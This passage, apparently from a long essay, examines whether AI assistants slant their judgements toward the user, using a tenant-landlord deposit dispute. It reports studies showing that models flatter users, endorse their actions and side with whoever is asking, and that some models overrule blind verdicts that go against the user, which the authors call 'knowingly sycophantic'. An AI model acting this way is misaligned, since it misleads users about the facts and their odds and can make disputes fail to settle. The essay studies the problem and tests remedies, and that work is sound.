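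These results are weaker evidence about partiality than they seem. A reminder of party loyalty works on people because they have a party. A model without a persona has none, so we would expect the reminder to fail even if models readily favour a side once they have one. When Miao and colleagues assigned agents opposing beliefs, the agents did produce opposing results. A user who says "I am the tenant" gives the model a side in much the same way.

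Missing answers are another weakness. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be scored on all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't answer often enough to be scored on any. Also, because the measure tests whether models resemble people, it could miss a serious bias that people don't have.

One comparison bears on whether models form judgements from evidence. In two of the studies, people and models rated the arguments for and against a policy and gave an opinion on it. Where people found the arguments in favour stronger, they also supported the policy more, and the relation was close (0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other). The relation was weaker for the models, at 0.38 to 0.77 in the first study and 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. Some of the gap in the second study arises because the human averages came from about four times as many responses and were therefore steadier.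 In the first study, the numbers of responses were equal, and the best model, Mistral Small 4, nearly matched people.

One would expect a loose connection between ratings and opinions from a model that answers each question separately. But Pate and colleagues collected each rating only once, so they could not tell whether reaching an opinion changed the ratings.

### A coherence-shift test for models

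Holyoak and Simon detected the shift in people by having them rate the same arguments before and after a verdict. A search found no experiment that does this with a language model and varies the user's side. The carpet dispute shows how one could work:

1. In separate conversations that do not mention the dispute, the model rates each piece of evidence from 0 to 100. How much does a blurred photograph like this one prove? How reliable is a one-word inventory entry?
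2. The model reads the whole file. One line says that the user is the tenant, the landlord, or a student with no stake in the case.
3. The model estimates the chance that the stain predates the tenancy.
4. The model rates each piece of evidence again. In half the runs, it does this before giving its estimate.

Some of this is easier with models than with people, because an experimenter can copy a conversation and ask for each rating in a separate copy, so that no rating influences another. The experimenter should also vary the order of the documents between runs. Some ratings must come before the estimate, because a model might otherwise adjust its ratings to fit an estimate it has already given.

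The student is the neutral condition. If the model's ratings move toward whatever conclusion it reaches for the student, it shows a coherence shift but is not necessarily partial. If they move toward the tenant when she asks and toward the landlord when he asks, the user's side is causing the shift.

The ratings can also show how much of the slant passes through the evidence. Suppose that in the student's runs, with clearer and blurrier photographs and fuller and barer inventories, the model's estimates follow this rule:

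estimate = 50 + 0.5 × (rating of photograph − rating of inventory)

When the tenant asks, the model rates the photograph 64 and the inventory 40, so the rule gives 62%. When the landlord asks, the ratings are 52 and 46, and the rule gives 53%. The changed ratings account for a gap of 9 points. If the model's actual estimates are 65% and 50%, the gap is 15 points, and the changed ratings don't account for the other 6.

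Two additions would help separate the explanations. In some runs, the experimenter would tell the model that only an independent examiner will see its answers, as in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. In others, the experimenter would randomly choose a verdict for the tenant or the landlord and insert it into the conversation as if the model had already given it.

| | Misreading | Misreporting | No separate judgement |
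|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the estimate | Lean toward the user | Do not lean in private | Change with wording and order as much as with the user |
| Estimate in private | As slanted as in public | Not slanted | As slanted as in public |
| Estimate worked out from the ratings | Close to the slanted one | Not slanted, using private ratings | A poor guide to the actual one |
| Ratings after an inserted verdict | Move part of the way toward it | Hardly move in private | Move to fit it, whichever side it favours |

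The private runs are essential for detecting misreporting, because a model that shades its estimate to please the tenant could shade its ratings as well. They are also the weakest part of the design, because they work only if the model treats them as private. If the model's weights are public, researchers could avoid relying on the model's own reports by using Chen and colleagues' method to find the layer at which "I am the tenant" starts to affect the computation. An effect that begins before the model has assessed the photograph, as the effect of a stated opinion begins before the model looks up an answer, would point to misreading. It would point to misreporting if the model first reached the same estimate for both users and the estimates diverged only in the last few layers.

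## Should an assistant be on its user's side at all?

An assistant can reasonably act on its user's behalf, but it serves her badly if it also takes her side when judging the facts. The tenant who wants her £600 back needs a persuasive letter, and she also needs to know how likely it is to work. Some people would model the assistant on a lawyer, and others on a trustee. Some go further and defend bias itself, as long as someone equally biased speaks for the landlord. Others would have the assistant care equally about the landlord and the tenant.

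### The lawyer's two duties

Lawyers already combine loyalty with candour. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, on which American states base their own rules, a lawyer presses her client's position as an advocate, but as an adviser she must use independent judgement and give candid advice (Rule 2.1). The official comment on that rule adds that she shouldn't withhold advice for fear that the client will dislike it, though she may put it as gently as honesty permits.

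Other rules limit what she can do for the client in public. She may not knowingly make a false statement of fact to a court or the other side, but she generally has no duty to volunteer facts that would help an opponent. At trial, she may not give her personal opinion on whether her client's cause is just or a witness is telling the truth. This helps keep her advocacy separate from her assessment of the facts, because everyone in the courtroom knows she is presenting the best case for one side, and she can't add weight to it with her own opinion.

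An assistant following these rules could write the tenant a letter that opens with the photograph and leaves out the dog, but not one that claims she had no pet or that an independent AI review had found in her favour. In private, it would tell her that the photograph is blurred and that the landlord will bring up the dog. It would also give her the same estimate of her chances that it would give the landlord from the same file.

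If the tenant asks only for the letter, the assistant has to decide whether to offer the estimate as well. According to the comment on Rule 2.1, a lawyer can usually wait for the client to ask, but may have to speak up if the client is planning something likely to have serious legal consequences for her. By that standard, the assistant could write a first letter without lecturing the tenant about the inventory, but it should warn her before she turns down a good offer or pays a court fee.

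This arrangement's weak point is that a duty of candour can't correct a misreading. Spamann's law students overrated the side they had argued even in an anonymous survey, and if an assistant misreads the evidence in the same way, its honest report will be slanted too.

### Does loyalty include bad news?

A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit, such as a trustee, a doctor or an investment adviser. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that companies whose chatbots behave like trusted advisers should have the same kind of duty. This duty would require a chatbot to disclose conflicts of interest. A chatbot recommending small-business loans, for example, would have to reveal that payday lenders had funded the platform.

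In fiduciary law, loyalty is more a rule against the fiduciary serving herself at the beneficiary's expense than a reason to take the user's side against the landlord. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies this rule to the company behind the assistant, which controls how the assistant responds, what it remembers and when it changes. If the company earns more by keeping users engaged, it has a reason to let the assistant agree with them when it should question them. Lange counts that conflict of interest as a breach even if no user is harmed, just as a trustee who invests the trust's money in her own venture is in breach even if the venture succeeds.

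Lange distinguishes between the measures that a company might train its assistant to improve. Training on feedback that tracks real benefit to users creates no conflict of interest. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for benefit, so relying on it is at first a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows about the problem and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. Training for retention or revenue is a conflict from the start, and the company must then eliminate the conflict, keep it from influencing decisions about users, or stop the activity.

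The duties of loyalty and care, taken together, are a better basis than the duty of candour for requiring the assistant to tell the tenant that her case is weak. Lange's duty of candour applies to facts about the service, such as a model update or a change to the assistant's memory. The duty of care requires competent and informed judgement, and a reply that spares the tenant's feelings but loses her a good settlement is hard to call competent. Erickson is more direct and expects a fiduciary agent to tell users when they are mistaken, even if this leaves them less satisfied in the short run.

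One objection is that a chatbot is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from a tool such as a hammer. Erickson replies that a chatbot, unlike a hammer, presents itself as an adviser, and that the duty can fall on the company anyway. Another objection is that a fiduciary assistant might become overbearing. Erickson answers that it should inform and warn without acting as a moral authority, so it could tell a user about vaping and mention the risks. The tenant could likewise say that she doesn't want to hear her odds, and the assistant could respect that, but her request wouldn't justify giving her false ones.

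Critics of earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across a whole industry, and feared that the label would crowd out stronger regulation. Lange tries to avoid these problems by covering only relationships in which a user comes to rely on an assistant over time. That would include the tenant's relationship with a general-purpose assistant he or she has confided in for months, but might exclude a single question about a carpet.

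A harder problem arises when the landlord uses the same assistant. The *Model Rules* forbid a lawyer to represent both sides of the same lawsuit, even if both clients consent, but an AI company can easily serve both without knowing it. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. The company can't do its best to win the dispute for each of them, but loyalty also includes candour, and it can give both an honest assessment.

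### Can two biased reasoners beat a neutral one?

The strongest case for bias starts from how people gather evidence. In a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, each side's supporters will look harder for evidence that helps their side. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, argue that human reasoning evolved for producing and judging arguments in discussion. On this view, a bias toward one's own side is a useful division of labour, because each person can concentrate on half of the case and leave the rest to the opponent.

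Group experiments give this some support. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave students a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when a member could have solved the puzzle alone, about 40% of them would have solved it, so discussion itself must have helped. But the experiment doesn't show that bias was what helped. The students had no side to defend, and people who simply started with different ideas could also have corrected each other.

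Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) make an economic argument in *Advocates* that does depend on having sides. Suppose a deposit scheme pays one neutral investigator based on the decision her findings lead to. If she finds one document that helps the tenant and another that helps the landlord, they cancel out and the result looks much the same as if she had found nothing, so it is hard to reward her for the effort. Paying two advocates, each for advancing one side, avoids this problem.

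An example with invented numbers shows both the advantage and its limits. Suppose there are ten useful facts about the carpet, five for each side, and a neutral investigator would find three for each. Two advocates would each find four that helped their own side and ignore the rest. An adjudicator who heard both would have eight facts instead of six, evenly divided. Now suppose that only the tenant has an advocate and the landlord finds one fact by himself. The adjudicator would hear four facts against one, a worse picture than the neutral investigator would have given.

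Even two equally able advocates can distort a case that isn't evenly balanced. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes an experiment in which participants playing lawyers searched harder when the early evidence went against their client. The extra searching made weak cases look closer to even than they were.

The argument also depends on someone hearing both sides, which doesn't happen in a private chat. When the tenant asks her assistant who is right, she hears only one biased reasoner before deciding whether to sue. Giving the landlord his own assistant doesn't help, because he hears only the other biased reasoner. The defence of bias therefore supports one-sided letters that go before an adjudicator, along with some way of helping a party who has no assistant, but it doesn't support giving either party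 a one-sided estimate of who is right.

### Should the landlord count as much as the tenant?

An assistant could instead give equal weight to everyone its answer affects. This is appealing because the landlord may be an elderly widow who needs the £600 more than the tenant does, regardless of which of them opened the app.

Suppose the tenant admits to the assistant that the dog was once sick on the carpet. If the assistant gave the landlord's interests as much weight as the tenant's, it would have a strong reason to tell him, or at least to refuse to write a letter that left it out. Users would soon learn to keep such things to themselves, and the assistant's estimates would get worse because it had less evidence. Some privacy and some loyalty in how the assistant acts therefore help it judge the facts well.

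Mediators and arbitrators owe both parties equal treatment, and an assistant could take on that role if both parties agreed. The *Model Rules* require a lawyer who serves as a neutral to tell any party without a lawyer that she doesn't represent them. If a letting agency provides an assistant to settle deposit disputes, the assistant should be at least as clear about whom it works for.

Equal concern for everyone affected is easier to defend when readers assume the work is neutral. If the letting agency's coding agent reports that dog owners damage more flats, any slant in the report will harm future tenants, and no opposing analyst will have seen the records. The agency can ask for an openly one-sided brief, but the agent shouldn't present it as a finding.

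None of this requires the assistant to rate the evidence differently. People who want it to act as the tenant's lawyer and people who want it to weigh everyone's interests equally can agree on how likely the stain is to be old. They disagree about whether the assistant should help her write the letter.

### What the developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for something close to the lawyer's two duties. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues say Claude should almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone, and they include white lies. The rule covers only sincere statements, so a persuasive essay written at a user's request is not a lie. Claude should also avoid flattery, share relevant information by default, and examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. A business may restrict what Claude does for its customers but may not turn Claude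 against their basic interests.

OpenAI leans a little more toward service. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". But it also tells the assistant not to flatter users or change its position just to agree with them. On objective questions, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The swap test applies nearly the same standard, but it changes who is asking as well as the wording. The *Model Spec* also says that, by default, the assistant should not mislead users by leaving out information that would materially change their understanding.

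OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later revisions. The December 2025 revision mainly added principles for users under 18. The 18 August 2026 revision clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters in disputes because people build their side of the story into the question. For example, a tenant who asks how to recover "the deposit my landlord stole" assumes that the landlord had no right to keep it.

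A business that deploys the assistant may be able to change some of these defaults. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules against lying and sycophancy as user-level rules in the February 2025 version. OpenAI ranks developers above users, so a developer's explicit instruction can override a user-level rule unless a higher rule forbids it. It is therefore riskier for the tenant to ask the letting agency's assistant who is right than to ask one she has chosen herself.

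These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models don't always comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules, calls the *Model Spec* "a north star". Neither company's document sets a maximum for partiality or requires a published swap test, so a user can't tell from the rules how far an assistant falls short.

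### What an agreeable adviser does to its user

Agreement can harm users even when no money is at stake. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, then tested how such endorsements affected 2,405 people.

The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the 49 is almost certainly a number of percentage points. In the study's preprint, the models responding to general requests for advice endorsed the user's action in an average of 87% of the replies that took a clear position, compared with 39% for humans. That is a difference of 48 points, but it means the models endorsed users more than twice as often. The rates for the other two sets of prompts were 51%, for Reddit posts whose writers other users had condemned, and 47%, for descriptions of harmful or dishonest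 acts. The headline figure is presumably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which rounds to 49. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats "49 percent more often" but gives the gaps for individual models in percentage points.

Only the first of those three figures compares models with a measured human rate. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts that people had condemned, and the harmful acts had no human replies to compare with.

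The advice figure also leaves out most of the replies, because most did not clearly approve or disapprove. Counting every reply in the Cheng and colleagues preprint gives a different impression:

| Replies to requests for advice | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Openly endorsed the user's action | 25% | 12% |
| Openly disapproved | 3% | 19% |
| Took no clear position | 72% | 68% |

The models did praise users more often, but the larger contrast is that they hardly ever told anyone they were wrong.

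For the experiments, two groups read a reply to a made-up conflict and imagined themselves as the person who had asked. The researchers varied the reply's tone in one group and its supposed author, human or AI, in the other. A third group discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In every group, some people got a reply or chatbot that took their side and others got one that told them they were in the wrong. These are the differences between the two, on seven-point scales:

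| | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Made-up conflict, author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to either measure in the table, and neither did telling people that an AI had written the reply.

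People also liked the supportive adviser more. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Their trust was 6% to 8% higher in its competence and 6% to 9% higher in its integrity. In written comments, 7% of the people who had talked to the supportive chatbot or read its replies called it fair or objective, about the same as the 8% for the critical one. Users apparently can't be relied on to notice when an adviser is taking their side.

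These comparisons include no neutral adviser. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than support making them surer. Likewise, the results on trust show only that people prefer an adviser who always supports them to one who always condemns them, and a fair adviser might do as well as either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

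The live chats also covered conflicts in which either person might have had a good case. Nobody knew who was right, so a participant who left more confident was not necessarily more mistaken. But the confidence is worrying because it came from a chatbot whose verdict the researchers had fixed in advance. The supportive chatbot also raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, even though the defenders of bias say someone has to hear that side.

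### How two confident sides miss a deal

In a legal dispute, misplaced confidence costs money. Suppose a plaintiff is suing for $100,000, a trial would cost each side $10,000, and the plaintiff has an even chance of winning. A trial is worth $50,000 − $10,000 = $40,000 to her, so she should accept any offer above that. The defendant can expect to lose $50,000 + $10,000 = $60,000, so he should pay anything up to that. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off than a trial.

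Now suppose each of them has an adviser who overstates their chances by 15 percentage points. The plaintiff believes she has a 65% chance of winning and will settle for no less than $55,000. The defendant also believes he has a 65% chance, which leaves her with 35%, so he will pay at most $45,000. They go to court and together spend $20,000 that they could have shared by settling.

| Adviser adds 15 points for | Plaintiff accepts at least | Defendant pays at most | Room for a deal |
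|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| The plaintiff only | $55,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| Both sides | $55,000 | $45,000 | None |

If both sides care only about the expected amount of money, a deal is possible when:

(plaintiff's estimate of her chance − defendant's estimate of her chance) × amount at stake ≤ combined costs of a trial

If both consult the same assistant about the same file, the difference in the brackets is the partiality that the swap test measures. Here the limit is 20 points and the advisers' partiality is 30. In the carpet dispute, suppose a hearing would cost the tenant and the landlord £60 each in fees and lost time, so the limit is again 20 points. If an assistant tells her she has a 65% chance of winning and tells him she has a 50% chance, they can still settle, but only between £330 and £360. If it told them both 50%, they could settle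 anywhere between £240 and £360.

The middle row of the table suggests that bias might get one side a better settlement if the other side is unbiased. A plaintiff who won't take less than $55,000 may end up with $57,500, when two well-informed parties might have settled at $50,000. But with an honest estimate she could still demand $57,500, knowing that her real chance was 50%, and back down if the defendant refused. If she believes a biased adviser, she will turn down $54,000 for a trial worth $40,000 to her.

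People do miss deals this way. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of participants read the same file, privately predicted what a judge had awarded, with a prize for accuracy, and then tried to settle. Delay cost both sides money. When participants knew their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $18,600 more than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed. Since chance decided who knew their side early, reading the file as a partisan must have caused the extra failures.

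Babcock and Loewenstein found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They asked presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own, a question that matters in pay talks. Salaries averaged about $700 more in the districts the unions named than in those the boards named, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. Some of the lists may have been bargaining positions rather than sincere beliefs, so the experiments with prizes for accuracy are stronger evidence.

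The participants in these experiments became biased without an adviser's help. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI assistant that favors its user makes real disputes harder to settle. It could do so only if people believed its estimates, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that many would.

An assistant could also counter its user's bias. Telling participants about the bias did not reduce it, because they tended to expect it in their opponents and not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case, the remedy Spamann cites, cut the gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700 and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. For the tenant, such a list would include the blurred photograph, the inventory and the dog.

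## Does hiding the user's side from the model help?

Hiding which party is the user can remove much of the slant that this information causes, but it can't correct a one-sided account. Putting the question to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't been told which party is the user works much better than telling the original to forget.

### How forensic laboratories limit what examiners know

A fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know whether the suspect has confessed, and knowing can change her judgement. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which examiners looked again at prints they had already compared. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic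 review by Cooper and Meterko, who found 29 studies showing confirmation bias across 14 forensic disciplines.

Laboratories can withhold a confession from an examiner, but she has to see the suspect's prints at some point, and they can bias her too. She may start finding features in a smudged print because the suspect's print has them. *Biased and Biasing* describes a remedy called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the evidence from the scene before she sees anything from the suspect. The FBI moved toward this order partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning behind its false identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, in the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains an expanded version that orders all the relevant information, starting with the most objective and least biasing. For example, a handwriting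 expert reads the disputed letter before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

A court could apply the same idea to expert witnesses by hiring them through a go-between, so that they don't know which side is paying. That should remove the cause of the allegiance effect, experts' tendency to favour the side that retains them. But no trial appears to have measured how much staged disclosure reduces examiners' errors, or compared blinded experts with experts who knew their side, so the 17% shows only how large the problem can be.

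### Why pretending not to know fails

Experimenters can test blinding directly on language models, because they can find out exactly what a model would have said without a given piece of information. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this with the small Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

The researchers began with 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They measured answers in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". The table shows how far each model's answers were, on average, from the answers it gave when the prompt left out race and gender.

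| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. A model can't unread part of its prompt, so to imitate ignorance it has to guess how the information is affecting it and correct for that, and the guess can be badly wrong. In a decision about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 normally favoured male applicants slightly (by 0.67), but when it tried to answer as if it didn't know their gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95.

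The table somewhat overstates how badly the instructions failed. Some instructions made the models more likely to say "yes" to everyone. The blind answers came from prompts without any such instruction, so part of the gap between the instructed and blind answers comes from the change in wording. The instructions did reduce some of the differences between groups.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which models used information even when they recognised that their character lacked it. The models played characters who heard speech in a language the characters didn't know. Ten of the 11 models correctly recognised what the character could understand in at least 87% of scenes, but their net use of the hidden content in those scenes was still 68 percentage points.

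Christian and Mazor then turned to 60 disputes between two parties, over matters such as an overhanging tree, an inheritance or dirty dishes. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts in full, one labelled "my side" and the other "their side". The model had to say whom it would side with, in one word, "You" or "Them". The experimenters swapped the labels and the order of the accounts, which makes this a swap test:

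bias = log-odds of siding with A when A is the user − log-odds of siding with A when B is the user

The average bias was 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. With a bias of 9.34 in an evenly balanced dispute, the model would side with A about 99% of the time when A is the user and 1% when B is. But a model forced into a one-word answer often has extreme log-odds to begin with, so even a bias this large may not flip its verdict. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of the disputes.

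Instructions did little to reduce Qwen's bias, which stayed above 11. GPT-4.1 still showed a significant bias toward the user when told "Answer as if you didn't know which party was me" or "Ignore the fact that one of these parties happens to be me". Telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 against the user.

### Asking a copy that never knew

Self-blinding replaces the pretence with real ignorance. In the carpet dispute, it would work like this:

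1. The assistant receives both accounts and the tenant's question.
2. It writes a new version that calls the parties "Person D" and "Person Q" and does not say which of them is asking.
3. It sends this version to a fresh copy of itself, which has no access to the conversation.
4. The copy gives its verdict.
5. The assistant reads the verdict and answers the tenant.

The models were bad at consulting a copy and at writing the question for it. In the disputes, Qwen hardly ever consulted one, and GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20% to 70% of runs, depending on the instruction. When they did, they often left out information the copy needed. Even in the simpler decisions about race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the questions it sent. Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the redacted disputes themselves and placed the copy's verdict in the conversation, so their main result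 shows how a model uses a blind verdict it is given, not whether it can obtain one unaided.

Both models usually accepted the verdict, but they were readier to overrule one that went against the user.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled a verdict against the user | 11% | 24% |
| Overruled a verdict for the user | 6% | 17% |
| Remaining partiality | 5 points | 7 points |

The last row follows from the other two. The copy doesn't know who the user is, so its verdict is the same whichever party asks, and only the uneven overruling can make the final answer depend on the user. (Qwen's overall rate of accepting verdicts, 85%, can't be right if the separate rates are, since it should fall between 89% and 94%.) Christian and Mazor report that the remaining bias was much smaller than with any instruction alone, but still statistically significant.

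They conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because the models sided with the user even with an unbiased answer in front of them. That may be so, but a model that misreads the evidence in the user's favour would also find an unfavourable verdict less convincing, and would overrule it in good faith. A slight preference for one of the permitted words, here "You", would produce the same pattern, as in the bets. The experiment also doesn't show that the models got any fact wrong, because the question was whom to side with, which depends on values as well as facts.

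A developer can also use blind answers in training, so that the assistant needs no second copy when it talks to users. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) compared a model's reply with fresh replies to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and penalised the model's reply if its substance differed. Three models with 12 to 20 billion weights became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics outside the training data.

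### Rewriting the story in the third person

A simpler kind of blinding only changes "I" to "someone". In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues rewrote their prompts this way for all 11 models. The figures in the first two rows are percentage points above the rate in human replies.

| Average of 11 models | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation, requests for advice | 50 | 40 |
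| Accepting the writer's framing, posts that readers condemned | 34 | 44 |
| Cleared both sides of the same conflict | 48% | 54% |

When the user's side was hidden, the replies became less soothing, but the models accepted the writer's framing more often and cleared both sides more often. GPT-5 cleared both sides in 36% of conflicts, up from 22%. Only three of the 11 models improved. Many replies still addressed the person in the story as "you".

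Sycophancy doesn't seem to depend on a particular label for the user. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on conversations that all replaced "user" with "John". The model was about as sycophantic toward people with other names as toward John. If a model is sycophantic toward anyone it answers, then one that reads about "a tenant" may treat the tenant as the person it is answering.

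The most impressive figure for third-person prompting comes from a different technique. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) gave models a position to defend while a user disagreed over five rounds. One prompt told the model "You are Andrew" and described Andrew as an independent thinker. They report that this reduced sycophancy by "up to 63.8%". The figure appears to come from Qwen2.5-7B, which held its position for an average of 0.83 rounds with the ordinary prompt and 4.02 as Andrew, a gain of 3.19 rounds, or 63.8% of the five. The name itself seems to have helped, because the model averaged only 1.10 rounds with the same description but no name ("You are an independent thinker").

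The Andrew prompt gives the model a character to play, but the model can still see the user's view, so this isn't blinding. A model can also hold an assigned position without being right. GPT-4o had little room to improve and went from 4.67 rounds to 4.83. When the user's question contained a false assumption, which is closer to a factual dispute, the prompt had no consistent effect.

Newer models may have less of this bias to remove. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) gave models Reddit conflicts told from the writer's point of view and again in a neutral third-person version. Their score is the share of cases in which the model blamed the writer more in the third-person version, counting unchanged judgements as half, so 0.5 means no overall lean. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. The older Llama 4 Scout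 scored 0.56, which means it was easier on the writer in the first-person version 12 percentage points more often than it was harder.

An instruction about tone could bring the lean back. When Isley and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to engage more receptively with the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. The tenant's app may include such an instruction. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a much smaller study of ambiguous social situations, models adopted the narrator's reading in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

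### What a redacted story still gives away

Suppose the tenant writes:

> My landlord is refusing to return £600 of my deposit over a stain that was there when I moved in. I even took a photo that day. He didn't look at the carpet once in two years. How do I prove he's wrong?

Rewriting this in the third person gives:

> A landlord is refusing to return £600 of a tenant's deposit over a stain that was there when the tenant moved in. The tenant even took a photo that day. The landlord didn't look at the carpet once in two years. How can the tenant prove the landlord wrong?

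Nobody would think the landlord had written it. It mentions the photograph but not the inventory or the dog. Words such as "refusing" and "even" make the tenant sound reasonable and the landlord stubborn, and the question is worded as if he is wrong.

Removing names is usually a weak way to hide who someone is. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested ways to protect people's privacy before a prompt leaves their computer. When someone's roles and relationships implied who they were, such as an executive whose spouse works for a competitor, at least 95% of the redacted texts still identified them. The test used only 20 texts and a small model as judge. The relationships had to stay because the prompts were about them, and the same problem applies to hiding the user's side from a model.

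The rewriting has also made one thing worse. In the tenant's message, the age of the stain was her claim, and a careful reader would allow for her interest in it. In the new version it is part of the narration, with nobody's name attached. That may be why the models in ELEPHANT accepted the writer's framing more often after the rewrite, although Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation. A better redaction keeps the source of each claim and asks a neutral question:

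> A tenant and a landlord disagree about whether a carpet stain predates the tenancy. The tenant says it does and has a blurred photograph from the first day. How likely is it that the stain was already there?

Blinding removes the tone and the loaded question, but it doesn't supply the inventory or the dog, which she never mentioned. Two perfectly blinded copies of the model, one given only the tenant's report and the other only the landlord's, would be as far apart as the two neutral judges in the earlier example, at 75% and 25%.

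Closing that gap takes more evidence. Christian and Mazor always supplied both accounts, so their results apply to disputes in which the assistant already has both. In an ordinary chat, the assistant would first have to ask the tenant what the landlord says and whether there was an inventory. The tenant can do much of this herself by switching off the assistant's memory, pasting both sides' documents into a new conversation, and calling the parties D and Q.

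### When the assistant needs to know who is asking

Some questions can't be answered well without knowing who the user is. Whether a medicine is safe can depend on the patient's age or whether she is pregnant, and what someone must do next about a deposit depends on whether she is the tenant or the landlord. So when Gaebler and colleagues removed demographic details, they kept whatever information the task required. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) takes the same approach and reports smaller differences in answer quality between groups of users.

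In self-blinding, the model that decides what is relevant already knows who the user is. If it is inclined to favour the tenant, it can leave out the dog as irrelevant, and the copy will then judge honestly but from a slanted account of the facts.

Forensic scientists have argued over the same trade-off. Critics of blinding say that context makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled forensic decisions mathematically. Irrelevant context can lead an examiner to accept weaker similarities as a match, and in his model this markedly raised the risk of convicting an innocent person. But his argument covers only irrelevant information, so it doesn't settle whether to hide a detail that is both informative and biasing.

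The tenant's identity as the user is a detail of that kind. Her word about the carpet is evidence, so deleting it would make the estimate worse. But the estimate doesn't depend on whether she or the landlord is typing. The copy should therefore be given the tenant's report that she saw the stain on her first day, but not the fact that she is the person asking.

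## Can fact-finding and advocacy be given to separate steps or systems?

An assistant can find the facts in one step and argue for its user in another. Blinding only hides the user's side from whatever judges the facts. Separation also keeps the argument from changing the findings, because software saves them before the arguing starts and shows them to the user next to the argument.

Suppose Maya, who owns a café, ordered a counter from a joiner for delivery by 1 May. Under their contract, the price drops by £200 for each day of delay, unless a change she asked for caused the delay. The counter came 20 days late, and she wants £4,000 back. The joiner says she changed the worktop by phone on 10 April, while she says the call only confirmed the original drawing. On 11 April she emailed him, "Glad we've settled the worktop." Nobody signed a change order, and the joiner was busy with another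 job that month.

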